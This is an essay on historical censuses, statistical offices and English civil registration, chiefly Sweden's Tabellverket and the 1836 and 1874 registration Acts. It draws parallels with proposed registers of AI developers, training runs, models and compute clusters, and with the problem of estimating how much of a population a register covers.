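# Nineteenth-century censuses and civil registration as a precedent for registers of AI compute and frontier models

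## Censuses, registers and training compute: the terms and the question

A census is a count of every person in a territory at a set time, which a government carries out by law and repeats at intervals. A register is an official list that stays up to date because someone must by law report each event as it happens. The most familiar kind is the civil register, in which a state records births, deaths and marriages. States in Europe and the Americas learned to run both between 1749 and the 1930s, slowly and with many failures.

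Some governments now require artificial intelligence developers to register themselves or their largest models, and researchers have proposed registers of computing hardware as well. Anyone who keeps such a register cannot tell from its entries alone what is missing, a problem nineteenth-century registrars knew well.

### Censuses and registers

Rulers have counted their subjects since Babylon, mostly in order to tax or conscript them. Four political scientists at Lund University, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016), in *The Lay of the Land*, separate the modern census from these older head counts by seven features, drawing on earlier work by Goyer and Domschke:

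1. Sponsorship. A law gives an administrative body the authority to hold the census and obliges people to answer.
2. Defined territory. The count covers an area with known borders, and later censuses state any change in them.
3. Universality. The count takes in every person in the area, once each, and does not estimate the total from a sample.
4. Individual enumeration. Each person has a separate record, so that the result is a table with a row for every person and a column for every characteristic.
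5. Simultaneity. The records describe everyone at the same moment, or as near to it as the census takers can manage.
6. Periodicity. The government repeats the count at regular intervals.
7. Publication. The results come out as summary figures as soon as possible.

STANCE's *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019), the guide to the data from the same Lund research programme, defines a "modern" census as one that enumerates individuals. If a priest lists the name, age and occupation of each of his 312 parishioners, rather than reporting only the total, a clerk in the capital can later work out how many widows over sixty live in the parish.

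The United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for a Vital Statistics System* (2014) defines civil registration as the "continuous, permanent, compulsory and universal" recording of vital events such as births, deaths and marriages. A child born the day after a census may wait ten years to appear in one, whereas a civil register should record the birth within the legal reporting period. Census takers can go from door to door, but a registrar mostly has to wait for a parent, a doctor or a relative of the dead to report the event. The United Nations recommends penalties for people who fail to report, but acknowledges that registration remains incomplete in a number of countries that have such penalties, chiefly because people there lack an incentive to register. Needing a certificate in order to vote is the kind of incentive it means.

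In its current recommendations on censuses, the United Nations accepts individual records from administrative registers in place of answers that officials collect door to door. A country with a good population register, a permanent and up-to-date record of every resident, can therefore take a census without visiting anyone.

### Offices, yearbooks and information capacity

A census or register is of little use until somebody processes the returns, the completed forms that people, officials or companies send in. A statistical office is a permanent government body that collects returns, checks them, turns them into figures and publishes the figures. Much of this work is dull and easy to underrate. For births and deaths, the United Nations advises offices to log the serial numbers of incoming reports, look for gaps or duplicates, raise problems with the local registrar, and suspect a breakdown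 when a district sends nothing for a week or a month.

A statistical yearbook is an official annual volume of figures from several government departments, on subjects such as population, the economy and political affairs. Brambor and colleagues find it harder to achieve than a census or a statistical office. Several departments must supply figures that can be combined in one volume, and the government must be willing to let its public and its enemies read them.

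Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues use the term information capacity for a state's ability to collect and process reliable information about what it governs. They measure it by institutions rather than results, because it would be circular to infer a state's capacity from its low crime rate and then use that capacity to explain the low crime rate. Whether a state held a census can be checked separately. Their 2016 paper uses the census, the statistical office and the yearbook. The journal version, *The Lay of the Land* (2020), adds civil registers and population registers and combines all five into an index for 85 states.

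Legibility, a related term from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is the degree to which people, land and customs have a standard form that officials can record and monitor from the centre. Scott gives an example in his essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). People in Durham, Connecticut, call a certain road the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names suit both towns, but an ambulance dispatcher needs a single name for it, Route 77.

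### Coverage, with an example

Coverage is the share of the people, events or models belonging on a list that are actually on it. If 1,000 children are born in a district in one year and the register includes 800 of them, its coverage is 80 per cent. The registrar cannot calculate that figure from the register alone, because it has no record of the other 200 births.

A second list, compiled independently, gets round this problem. If a survey of households finds 500 births and clerks can match 400 of them to entries in the register, the register has recorded four-fifths of the births in the survey. If it recorded the district's other births at the same rate, its 800 entries are four-fifths of a total of 1,000. The two lists together contain 900 different births (400 on both, 400 only in the register and 100 only in the survey), so an estimated 100 are missing from both. Chandrasekaran and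 Deming published this method in 1949, and the United Nations still describes it as a way to test a civil register.

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent. If families who avoid the registrar also avoid the survey, more births will be missing from both lists than the calculation allows for. If that number were 300 instead of 100, the district would have had 1,200 births and the register would have covered 67 per cent of them, but the clerks would still report 80 per cent. A selective second list also gives a misleading estimate, so the United Nations advises against using hospital, school or baptism records to estimate overall coverage.

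A census offers a rougher check. The number of infants under one that it counts should roughly equal the births of the previous twelve months minus the infants who have died, although census takers tend to miss babies too. A register can also include every birth and still have wrong dates or other mistakes in its entries. The United Nations calls this "content error" and distinguishes it from coverage error.

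### Training runs, FLOP and compute thresholds

Regulators most often measure AI by computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the life of an AI system into development, when a company builds it, and deployment, when people use it. Training uses more compute than any other step of development. The developer runs a large body of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the network gets better at its task. One such process from start to finish is called a training run.

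Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second would have to run at full speed for more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while 10,000 such chips working together would need less than twelve days. Training runs of this size therefore use a compute cluster, a large set of linked AI chips that can work on one run.

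A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers often use such a threshold to define frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. Older registers have similar cut-offs. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of frontier models and points to the European Union's rules on chemicals, which apply when a company makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year.

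A regulator can state such a threshold in one number, and Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easy to measure and report. But compute is only a proxy for what the model can do, which is presumably what the lawmaker cares about, and Sastry and colleagues grant that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less compute. People may also change their behaviour in response to a proxy. France taxed houses for more than a century by counting their doors and windows, a fair guide to a dwelling's size, and Scott recounts in his Cato Unbound essay that peasants began building with as few openings as possible.

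A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, which trained Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that pace, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about a year and a half.

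### Four things an AI register can list

The unit in a birth register is obvious, since each birth gets one entry. An AI register could list developers, models, training runs or clusters, and the choice determines who has to report and when. For example, a company might rent a cluster from a cloud provider and start three training runs on it. One run fails, another produces a model that the company keeps for its own staff, and the third produces a model that it releases in a large and a small version.

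A register of developers would have a single entry for all this, the company. That entry would still be useful. As McKernon and colleagues point out, ordinary company registration exists partly so that courts and agencies know whom to serve with legal papers, and such an entry needs updating only when the company changes.

Their own proposal is a register of models. Before deploying a qualifying model to the public, the developer would report its size, training compute, data, hardware and test results, and would then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Developers could group related models into families, so large and small versions of a model might share an entry. A model kept for internal use would never appear, because it is never deployed to the public. Businesses that use frontier models would have to verify that those models are on the register. This would give developers a reason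 to register their models, somewhat as a useful birth certificate gives parents a reason to register a birth.

A register of training runs would have three entries, including one for failure, and the first report could be due before any model existed. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring both cloud providers and developers to report training compute. An authority could then compare the two reports on the same run.

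The cloud provider is the obvious party to report a cluster, because it owns the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also separates use from ownership when it estimates the compute that the largest developers use, because some of them rent most of it from other companies. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if the chips sit in different places, so a cluster is not always a building that an inspector could visit. They also suggest an international register of the chips themselves.

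Coverage means something different for each of these. A government with a complete register of developers may still not know how many large training runs took place last year. Models, at least, can be checked against a second list. In one undated count, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and an official could compare a model register with such a list much as the clerks matched births. This check has the same weakness as the example above, because Epoch AI bases its counts on models that developers have publicly announced. A model that a company trains without telling anyone is likely to be missing from both the list and the register.

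### In what order?

In the countries that Brambor and colleagues studied, the census generally came first, then the statistical office, then the yearbook, although states that began after the mid-nineteenth century often set up all three at about the same time. Their 2016 paper did not count civil registers, so it does not show where a register belongs in this sequence. In Sweden, the register came before the census. The Swedish census of 1749, which they treat as the first modern census of a populous nation, drew on the births, deaths and marriages that parishes already recorded.

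One can argue for putting either the census or the register first. A census gives the registrar the outside count needed to tell how many births have gone unrecorded, while a register can supply the names from which to take a census. Dates of adoption can't settle the matter, because STANCE counts a state as having a civil register in any year it maintained a register of births, with no minimum for coverage, and a register can exist for decades while missing a large part of what it should contain. The historical question is whether states needed a census, a statistical office and a yearbook before their registers worked, and if so, which had to come first.

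## Censuses, statistical offices and yearbooks, 1749 to 1885

Sweden could count its people in 1749 because its clergy had already written most of them down. The church law of 1686 required every parish clergyman to list his parishioners house by house and to record baptisms, marriages, burials and changes of residence in the parish book. For about forty years, nobody seems to have thought of adding up the entries. When an official named Jakob von Hökerstedt suggested something similar around 1728, the royal council rejected the idea, comparing it to King David's numbering of the people, which God punishes with a plague in the Bible.

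The next attempt failed because the dioceses reported their figures in different ways. In 1736 the government ordered them to report their births and deaths since 1721. According to *Svensk befolkningsstatistik 1749-1859* (2018), a guide to the surviving returns by CEDAR, a research centre at Umeå University, some dioceses divided their figures by sex and age, others sent only totals, and many left gaps. Clerks could not add such figures together. The remedy was the Tabellverket (roughly "the table system"), a set of identical printed tables for the whole kingdom, which then included Finland.

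### From the parish to Stockholm

A committee of the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, designed the tables in 1747, apparently with help from the Academy of Sciences. The Finnish writer August Hjelt printed the committee's proposal to the king in *Det svenska tabellverkets uppkomst, organisation och tidigare verksamhet* (1900). The committee wanted 3,420 sets of each table, every set with a sheet for each of the next 25 years, and a specimen sheet with invented figures to show the clergy how to fill in the tables.

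The first returns covered 1749. Skatteverket's *Den svenska folkbokföringens historia under tre sekler*, a history of population registration from the Swedish tax agency, gives their route and timetable:

1. Parish. After the end of the year the clergyman filled in the tables from his own books. One sheet had births, marriages and deaths by month, and the dead by age, sex and 33 listed causes. The other had the living by age, sex, marital status and social rank or occupation. In towns the magistrates counted from house to house and gave him the results.
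2. Deanery. In February he sent his bound book of tables to the dean, who supervised a group of parishes. The dean added the parishes together, kept a copy and returned the books.
3. Diocese. The dean's table went to the consistory, the bishop's governing council, within the same month. By the end of March the consistory sent each county governor the figures for the part of the diocese that lay in his county.
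4. County. The governor added up the parts and sent the result to Stockholm by the end of April.
5. Kingdom. The Chancery College, a central government board, combined the counties into one general table.

A parish's figures thus went through four rounds of addition by hand, and an error in any round carried through to the final totals. The clergy were assured in notes on the forms that a child could put the figures together. In his letter of November 1748, the king promised that a clergyman with a well-kept parish list could draw up the population table in a few hours.

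The Swedish clergy had trouble filling in the forms. Births came under the heading "baptised", so clergymen were unsure how to record a child born in December and baptised in the new year. The table of causes of death had no space for causes it did not list. Social rank gave the most trouble, because one man could belong to several classes. After the clergy complained at the Riksdag of 1752, the king let them send the population table every third year instead of every year, and from 1775 they sent it every fifth. In 1756 the Riksdag committee refused to revise the form until the 25-year stock of printed sheets had run out, so the clergy worked with its known faults until 1773.

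In Stockholm, Edvard Carleson of the Chancery College was given the job of adding up the final totals. He recruited three other members of the Academy of Sciences, including the astronomer Pehr Wargentin. All four had other jobs and were unpaid for this work. They finished the general table for 1749 at the end of 1755, more than five years late. Hjelt found that it gave a population of 2,082,005 by age, 2,124,662 by marital status and 2,070,469 by rank, while the accompanying report gave 2,132,619. The highest figure is only about 3 per cent above the lowest, which is respectable for a first attempt, but all four figures came from the same parish lists, so comparing them can't show how many people the lists missed.

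Some of the later errors were much larger. The tables listed 71,952 people in Västerås county in 1751 and only 56,190 in 1754, probably because somebody had left out the part of the county that belonged to the diocese of Uppsala. Mistakes in the tables also led Wargentin and his colleagues to believe that 6,000 or 7,000 people were emigrating every year. The Riksdag committee was alarmed and proposed better conditions for the poor to keep them at home. Wargentin did not show until 1780 that most of this apparent emigration came from errors in the returns.

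In October 1756 the king made the four men a permanent body, the Table Commission. According to Brambor and colleagues, it was probably the first official statistical institution in the world. Its secretary received a small salary, but the members remained unpaid.

### "A great secret"

The government expected these figures to be useful in several ways. The king's letter mentions bread for the people in years of crop failure and medicine against epidemics, and the Riksdag committee also wanted to know how long Swedes lived so that the state could sell life annuities. One committee member gave the example of Orsa, a parish where people died unusually young and women outnumbered men. An inquiry had blamed the water that the men drank in the grindstone quarries. He thought reliable tables would help the government find such places and steer people towards healthier work.

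Yet the committee asked the king to keep the population total "as a great secret" before anyone had counted a single parish. The Academy of Sciences and the medical board could see the births and deaths, but only the king and his government would have the total, apart from one copy for the State Office, the treasury board. Governors and bishops had to keep their own copies under seal. Hjelt attributes this secrecy to fear that Sweden's enemies would learn how few people it had. When the Riksdag committee saw the tables in 1756, it was very pleased to have something no other nation had, then reflected gloomily on how empty the country was.

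In 1761 the Commission asked permission to print some of the findings, arguing that the officials who supplied the figures would take more trouble if they understood what the figures were for. The king agreed in July 1762, though the population total remained secret. Brambor and colleagues date the first official report to 1761, but according to Hjelt that report went to the Riksdag and the Commission never had it printed.

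Statistics Sweden, today's statistical office, dates the first publication of the total to 1764. The figure was 2,383,113 people in Sweden and Finland in 1760. It probably appeared in a paper on the kingdom's population by the Commission's secretary, Edvard Runeberg, which the Commission approved in April 1764 and the Academy printed. Some people still objected to publication. In October 1765 Bishop Petter Filenius, who had overseen the printing of the original forms, complained that he had found a table in a bookshop giving the population of every province. A few months later one Riksdag committee refused to show another the Commission's report, and gave way only after special permission was granted.

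The government also learned from the tables how many people were missing from its tax lists. In February 1765 it ordered the clergy to check those lists. The clergy objected that this would turn them into tax officers, the other estates of the Riksdag supported them, and the government withdrew the order in September. The clergy had reason to object, because they had kept the lists for taxation and conscription in the early seventeenth century, and CEDAR notes that this had made the peasants suspicious of them. In the 1750s Wargentin still noticed that too many people just over fifteen passed as younger and too many just under sixty passed as older, which he attributed to avoidance of the poll tax.

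### Britain and the United States

In Britain a similar fear of informing the enemy helped prevent a count altogether. In 1753 Thomas Potter, a member of parliament, introduced a bill for an annual census. Blayney's *Potter Proposal for a UK census*, an older account on a local-history page, adds that he wanted a general register of births, deaths and marriages and a count of paupers. The overseers of the poor, the parish officers who collected the local tax for poor relief, would have done the counting.

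William Thornton, the MP for York, led the opposition. Bailey's *Parliament and the Prying Proclivities of the Registrar-General* reports that he told the House of Commons he had never been "more astonished and alarmed". According to the encyclopaedia entry *Census Act*, opponents said that the figures would help foreign enemies, that the count was an affront to British liberty, and that people would resist it. Others expected taxes and forced enlistment to follow, and predicted that Englishmen would end up in the "canvas frock and wooden shoes" of the French. Some of this was exaggerated for effect, but a householder whose overseer already collected the poor rate had some reason to connect counting with taxing. The bill passed the Commons but failed in the House of Lords.

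The United States took its first census in 1790 to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population, a purpose that ordinary citizens could see some benefit in. The Constitution requires this division and a new count every ten years. Congress gave the work to the marshals, the law officers of the federal courts, who hired assistants to go from house to house. Anyone over sixteen who refused to answer faced a fine. Each assistant had to post a copy of his list in two public places, where neighbours could check it. Swedish governors had only recently stopped sealing their lists. The marshals counted about 3.9 million people. George Washington thought the true number was higher, because some people had refused to answer on religious grounds and others had concealed members of their household for fear of a tax.

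In 1800 Charles Abbot introduced a census bill at the suggestion of John Rickman, a writer on economic questions, and this time nobody in parliament opposed it. Britain was at war with France and short of food. UK Census Records' *The Origins of the First UK Census*, a blog post that is careless with names and dates, says Abbot used both facts to persuade the prime minister. This is plausible, because a government that has to buy grain needs to know how many people it must feed, and the Swedish king had given much the same reason in 1748. The post also describes a request to the American minister in London for details of how his country took its census.

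The count took place on 10 March 1801 and found 9.168 million people in England and Wales and 1.599 million in Scotland. Overseers of the poor did the work in England and Wales, as Potter had intended, and schoolmasters did it in Scotland. The clergy supplied figures for baptisms, marriages and burials from their parish books. Britain had no statistical office, so Rickman prepared the published tables himself for this census and the next three.

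Neither country yet had a separate record for each person, which the stricter definitions of a modern census require. The American marshals wrote down the head of each household and the number of other people in it. According to History Today's *Recorded History*, the first four British censuses only counted the population. Britain began recording individuals in 1841, when the General Register Office, the new national office for births, deaths and marriages, first ran the census. Brambor and colleagues say that England began to enumerate individuals "shortly after" 1801, which is too early.

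### Offices that closed and offices that lasted

A government can borrow overseers or marshals for a few weeks to take a census, but a statistical office needs staff and money every year, even when no minister wants figures from it. Several early offices did not get this regular support.

Denmark and Norway, then two kingdoms under one crown, opened a Tabulating Office in 1797 to improve on their disappointing earlier counts. In 1769 the parishes had sent in only summaries, and the first Danish count to record individuals came in 1787. The office also had to examine the public accounts, and it had far too few staff. It failed to complete the enumeration of 1801, and the government abolished it in 1819.

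France opened its Bureau de Statistique in 1800. The Revolution had abolished the old estates and privileges, so it made more sense than before to count people in the same categories everywhere and add up the results. Such figures were useful to Napoleon's government in principle, but it was preoccupied with war and closed the bureau in 1812, the year it invaded Russia. France did not have a statistical office again until 1833.

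The Prussian statistical office opened in 1805 at the king's urging. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, the government shut the office and banned statistical publications. It reopened the office in 1810 because the defeat had forced Prussia to rebuild its administration. The new office worked for the senior officials who were doing the rebuilding.

Sweden's Table Commission nearly ended the same way, though without a military disaster. It sent its last report to the Riksdag in 1772 and then published almost nothing for two decades. Its founders died and nobody replaced them, and by 1790 only one member was left. The new secretary, Henrik Nicander, another astronomer, found that some parishes had run out of forms years before and that the naval town of Karlskrona had sent no population figures at all before 1772. But most of the clergy had kept filling in their sheets, so he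 still had data to work with. His instructions included storing the growing piles of tables in the observatory. In 1792 he had the deans' tables sent straight to the Commission, which complained that the figures had until then passed through too many hands.

The offices founded from the 1820s onwards were much more likely to last. Guatemala opened one in 1825, the Netherlands in 1826, Austria in 1829 and Belgium in 1831, and the British Board of Trade set up a statistical department in 1832. In the STANCE dataset of 86 states and territories, only France, Germany and Denmark ever abolished a statistical office, and all three had opened their first by 1805.

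It is harder to establish why the later offices lasted. Many of them belonged to a department that needed figures for its own work, such as the finance ministry in Norway, the audit office in Austria or the Board of Trade in Britain. The Board had collected plenty of statistics before 1832, but much of the material had stayed in its files and no administrator had used it. In 1834 Denmark instead set up a Tabulating Commission of senior officials from several departments, the people whose co-operation the old office had lacked. An independent Statistical Bureau replaced the commission in 1850. With both the departmental offices and the Danish commission, somebody with influence would have noticed if the figures stopped.

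Peace must also have helped the new offices survive, so good design cannot be the only reason they did. No European war between 1815 and 1848 was on the scale of Napoleon's, which had closed the French and Prussian offices. But war cannot be the whole explanation. Sweden's Commission survived the loss of Finland in 1809, and Denmark-Norway's office failed mainly because it lacked staff.

### Societies, congresses and yearbooks

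The new offices also had supporters outside government. Enthusiasts founded statistical societies in Manchester in 1833, London in 1834 and Boston in 1839. These were private clubs of doctors, bankers, clergymen and politicians who collected figures on schools, wages and disease. They could not force anyone to answer questions, but they gave officials an audience, and their members could complain when a government published too little. Brambor and colleagues credit them with supporting the official agencies, although nobody has measured how much difference they made.

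Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, linked the societies with the offices. He had encouraged the founders of the London society, and from 1841 he presided over Belgium's Central Statistical Commission, which planned the census of 1846. After a trial in Brussels in 1842, Belgian officials recorded every inhabitant by name, household by household, in October 1846, and combined the count of people with surveys of farming and industry. The communes then used the results to start population registers, whereas in Sweden the registers had come before the counts.

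Quetelet was also the main organiser of the first International Statistical Congress, which met in Brussels in 1853. Official statisticians and scholars from different countries compared their methods there and tried to agree on common ones, so that their tables would be comparable. They recommended that censuses record people by name and be repeated every ten years. A later meeting, in St Petersburg in 1872, drew up a list of questions that every census should include.

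Governments sent delegates to the Congress but did not have to follow its resolutions. When the Congress set up a permanent commission in the 1870s, the German government objected, and the Congress did not meet again after 1876. Its successor, the International Statistical Institute, was founded in London in 1885 as a society of individual members. By then common standards had spread widely, although nobody could enforce them. Brambor and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect these standards of a modern state, which may explain why late starters tended to set up their institutions together.

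Yearbooks spread more slowly. Austria published the first, the *Tafeln zur Statistik der österreichischen Monarchie*, in 1828, a year before it had a central statistical office, though the office usually came first. Britain's *Statistical Abstract* followed in 1854, France's yearbook in 1878 and Germany's in 1880. Sweden had published an official summary of its statistics since 1870, but Statistics Sweden dates the first proper yearbook to 1914, 165 years after the first Swedish census. Sweden's Table Commission had relied on the clergy's returns, and the central office that replaced it in 1858 began with population and added municipal finance and savings banks later.

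### Chile's three counts

Chile tried to take a census in 1831 and again in 1843, but both times the returns were incomplete. The third attempt, in 1854, reached most of the population. Brambor and colleagues count it as the first modern census outside Europe and the United States.

A Chilean official planning a census in 1854 could learn from Belgium how to record people by name, and from Sweden's early tables what problems arose when a form was ambiguous or when church and county boundaries did not match. The Brussels congress had just discussed these methods. Brambor and colleagues argue that such exchanges allowed late adopters to learn census-taking from countries with more experience. They also see a political motive, since a successful census made a young Latin American republic look like the established nations of Europe and North America and so helped its leaders win recognition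 abroad.

The congress can't have done much for Chile, which held its census only a year later. Domestic causes are more likely. Chile had founded a statistical office in 1843, the year of its second failed count, so the office was eleven years old by 1854. The country also had two failed counts to learn from. The dates fit either explanation, and both are probably partly right.

Foreign experience helped less in reaching people outside the state's control. Chile's 1854 census left out indigenous peoples and the inhabitants of remote areas, so its coverage was good only where officials could already go.

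## Civil registration in England and Wales, 1836 to 1880

Reaching people was easier in England than in Chile. The English clergy lived close to almost every family and had kept registers for three centuries. But they recorded only Church of England ceremonies, and a growing share of the population held its ceremonies elsewhere. In 1836 Parliament set up a secular register for everyone, which took about forty years to cover nearly every birth.

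### What the parish registers left out

In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered every parish to keep a book of weddings, christenings and burials in a coffer with two locks, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Registration* (1860). Because the books recorded christenings rather than births, a child who died unbaptised had no entry. Children of Baptists, Catholics and other families outside the established church were also missing, unless their parents had them christened in the parish church. Quite a few parents did, because the law gave Anglican registers a standing that it denied to all others. Even a carefully kept chapel register counted for less than the messiest Anglican one, according to *Early civil registration*, a talk by Audrey Collins for the National Archives.

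In the 1830s most people seldom had to prove their age or parentage, but an heir might have to. Edward Higgs's *A cuckoo in the nest?* (1996) traces the 1836 registration law largely to lawyers who wanted safer evidence of property ownership. Even a good entry in an Anglican parish register was useless if nobody could find it. Thomas Lister, the first Registrar-General, wrote in his annual report of 1839 that people had given up searches through more than 10,000 parish books because nobody alive knew which parish to look in.

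### Districts borrowed from the Poor Law

The Births and Deaths Registration Act of 1836 created the General Register Office in London and a network of local registrars. A Marriage Act of the same year let dissenters marry in their own chapels. The Treasury paid for the London office, and the local poor rate paid for most of the rest.

Parliament used the Poor Law unions as registration districts instead of drawing new ones. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 had begun to group parishes into these unions, each under a Board of Guardians that looked after the poor. The guardians divided each union into smaller districts and chose a registrar of births and deaths for each. Their clerk had first refusal of the post of superintendent registrar, which involved supervising the union's registrars.

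By the end of 1838 there were 618 superintendents, 500 of them clerks to guardians. Of the 2,193 registrars, 1,021 already worked for the Poor Law, most of them as medical officers or as relieving officers, who dealt with applications for poor relief. These men already knew their districts and visited many of the houses in them.

The Poor Law districts used for registration also did not cover all of England and Wales. Parliament postponed the start from March to July 1837, which gave time to set up 33 more boards of guardians, but 1,329 parishes and other places still had no guardians. The Poor Law Commissioners had to put most of them into temporary districts. Some small areas belonged to no parish, and no registrar could lawfully record a birth there until Parliament passed an amending Act the day before registration began.

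### One birth, from the doorstep to the index

In 1838, local registrars in England and Wales had to find out about births themselves, by calling at houses if necessary. The registrar wrote down when and where the child was born and who the parents were, and the parent who gave the information signed the entry.

The Spectator's *The Registration Act — The Marriage Act*, a summary from August 1836, says a registrar earned 2s 6d for each of the first twenty births or deaths he entered in a year and a shilling for each one after. A registrar with 400 entries a year therefore earned £21 10s. Few could live on that, so most had other jobs. Collins found fierce competition for posts in the big cities, while some country posts paid so little that nobody would take them. Winchester's district absorbed Avington's within about a month of the start of registration.

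After the end of March the registrar copied out the quarter's entries. The superintendent compared the copy with the original book, certified the copy and sent it to London. He also signed the registrar's account, which the guardians would not pay without his signature. The original stayed in the district, so a fire in either place would not destroy the only record.

Clerks at Somerset House in London checked every entry for erasures, gaps and mistakes. In the first year, the office received 847,149 entries on more than 80,000 sheets. It sent 10,831 letters to registrars about the copies and the faults in them, and another 3,221 to the clergy, who still recorded the marriages they performed. It then bound the sheets by district and stored them in fireproof cases.

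The last step was to compile the national index. Transcribers copied each person's surname, forename and district, and the volume and page of the entry, on to sheets, which they cut into slips. Sorters put the slips in alphabetical order, and other clerks, many of them paid by the page, wrote the finished list on parchment. Anyone could search a year's entries for a shilling and buy a certified copy for 2s 6d.

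Lister thought it almost impossible for a mistake to get through the checks. Collins, who worked with the indexes for years, has seen names squeezed between the lines and whole blocks out of order, and she blames a shortage of staff. A birth that a searcher can't find may therefore be on the register but missing from the index.

### Whose duty was it to report?

The 1836 Act placed the main duty on the registrar, who was "required to inform himself carefully of every Birth". It said that a parent "may" give notice within 42 days (quoted in David Annal, *1874 Registration of Births*, 2019). Parents had to answer the registrar's questions only "upon being requested so to do" (quoted in Anglia Research, *The history behind your birth certificate*), so a mother whom no registrar visited broke no law by not reporting a birth.

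The Act set no specific penalty for parents who refused to answer. In January 1839 Mary Shaw, a poor woman from Thurlaston in Leicestershire, was nevertheless taken to court for refusing. She had told the registrar that she would have her child baptised at the church as usual, and the Registrar General's office had warned her that the courts could punish disobedience to a statute even if the statute named no penalty. John Wainwright of Sheffield had given a similar defence in October 1837, when he refused to sign the register. According to The Family Recorder's *Birth registration* (2011), officials had the newspaper report of his case printed as a handbill to show other reluctant parents.

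Many people believed that baptism made registering a birth unnecessary, and some clergymen encouraged this belief. Collins found a complaint from October 1837 in which the registrar of Wolverhampton said that the parishioners of a Reverend Boyle were refusing to register their children, often at his prompting. Most clergymen did not obstruct registration. Resistance in England was local and mostly consisted of not reporting births, although there was at least one riot.

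The Act also restricted late registration. After 42 days, parents had to go before the superintendent and pay 7s 6d, and after six months nobody could register the birth, under penalty of £50. The restriction was meant to keep doubtful entries out of the register, but it also excluded some true ones.

The Births and Deaths Registration Act of 1874, in force from January 1875, required the father and mother to report a birth within 42 days. If they failed, the duty passed to the occupier of the house, anyone present at the birth and whoever had charge of the child. The text of the Act in the Irish Statute Book sets a fine of up to forty shillings for parents who did not report. The registrar still had to find out about every birth, and he could now send a written demand to a parent who had not reported one. Registration was free for three months, cost up to five shillings for the rest of the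 first year, and remained possible after that with the Registrar General's permission.

Historians disagree about when civil registration became compulsory. The General Register Office's account, in the International Institute for Vital Registration and Statistics' *Vital Registration and Marriage in England and Wales* (1979), gives 1874. Annal and Collins call that a myth and point to the early prosecutions. They disagree mostly about wording, since parents had to answer questions from 1837 and had to come forward unasked from 1875.

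### How many births were missing

Registrars entered 74,588 births in the first quarter, July to September 1837, and 121,781 in the fourth. The first figure was lower partly because births before July did not count, and because many parents of children born in August and September took the full six weeks allowed for registration, so those births were entered in the next quarter.

In Birmingham the superintendent registrar, William Pare, estimated that 340 births had gone unregistered in the first quarter, when 677 were registered. For the second quarter he estimated 118 unregistered births, against 905 registered. By his estimates, coverage rose from 67 to 88 per cent. His totals for the two quarters, 1,017 and 1,023, are almost the same, which suggests that he assumed a fixed number of births and subtracted those registered.

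The British demographer David Glass published the best-known estimate for the whole country in 1951. England had no independent list of births to match against the register, such as American officials later had, so Glass estimated births from the number of children in the census. In an invented example, a census finds 700 children under five in a district, and death rates imply that four-fifths of the children born there in the past five years are still alive. This means 875 children were born. If the register has only 800 births for those years, its total must be multiplied by 1.094 to correct it.

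Glass estimated that registered births in England and Wales in 1841 to 1845 had to be multiplied by about 1.094 to give the true total, so roughly 8.6 per cent of births were missing from the register. The office registered 512,158 births in 1841, and at that rate about 48,000 more went unregistered. The factor then fell steadily to 1.0 by 1880, with no sudden drop after the 1874 Act.

These figures are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. *Estimating completeness of birth registration in South Africa, 1996–2011*, which uses a similar calculation, warns that the result depends heavily on how well the census counted young children. Victorian census takers missed some babies and wrote down wrong ages for others. Glass called his results very approximate and thought they probably understated the number of unregistered births, especially in the early years.

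William Farr, the physician who ran the office's statistics for most of this period, estimated that about 5 per cent of births had gone unregistered. The calculation appears in the annual report that George Graham, Lister's successor as Registrar-General, signed in March 1878, though later writers credit it to Farr. It assumes that the true birth rate had been 36 per 1,000 people in every year since 1837. At that rate, about 1.44 million births were missing from the registers, which recorded 26.1 million.

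The two estimates are closer than they look, because Farr's 5 per cent is an average over thirty-nine and a half years and Glass's 8.6 per cent covers only five early ones. If Glass's factor fell in a roughly straight line, the average is between 4 and 5 per cent missing.

Farr's and Glass's estimates disagree about individual years, because Farr's method treats any change in the recorded birth rate as a change in the share of births registered. In 1841 the recorded rate was about 32 per 1,000, so by his method nearly 11 per cent of births were missing, more than Glass found. In 1876 the recorded rate was 36.6, which would mean that registrars had entered more births than took place. Glass's method is better here because it allows the true birth rate to change.

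Both estimates count against the claim, which Annal often encountered among family historians, that up to 30 per cent of births before 1875 went unregistered. But on Glass's figures, several births in every hundred still went unregistered in the mid-to-late 1840s, so Annal seems too generous in judging that registration was by then about as complete as anyone could expect.

### Why coverage rose

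Fines for parents who failed to report births came too late to explain most of the improvement. Graham wrote in 1878 that the facts proved "the defects were diminishing before the law was enforced by penalties". Annal and The Family Recorder point out that the number of registered births fell slightly in 1875, the first year of the new fines.

That fall is weak evidence by itself, because the number of children born also varies from year to year. If Glass's factor fell in a straight line, only about 1.5 per cent of births were still unregistered in 1874, so the fines could not have achieved much. Graham thought the Act had made registration more complete, and he may well have been right about the last few thousand births.

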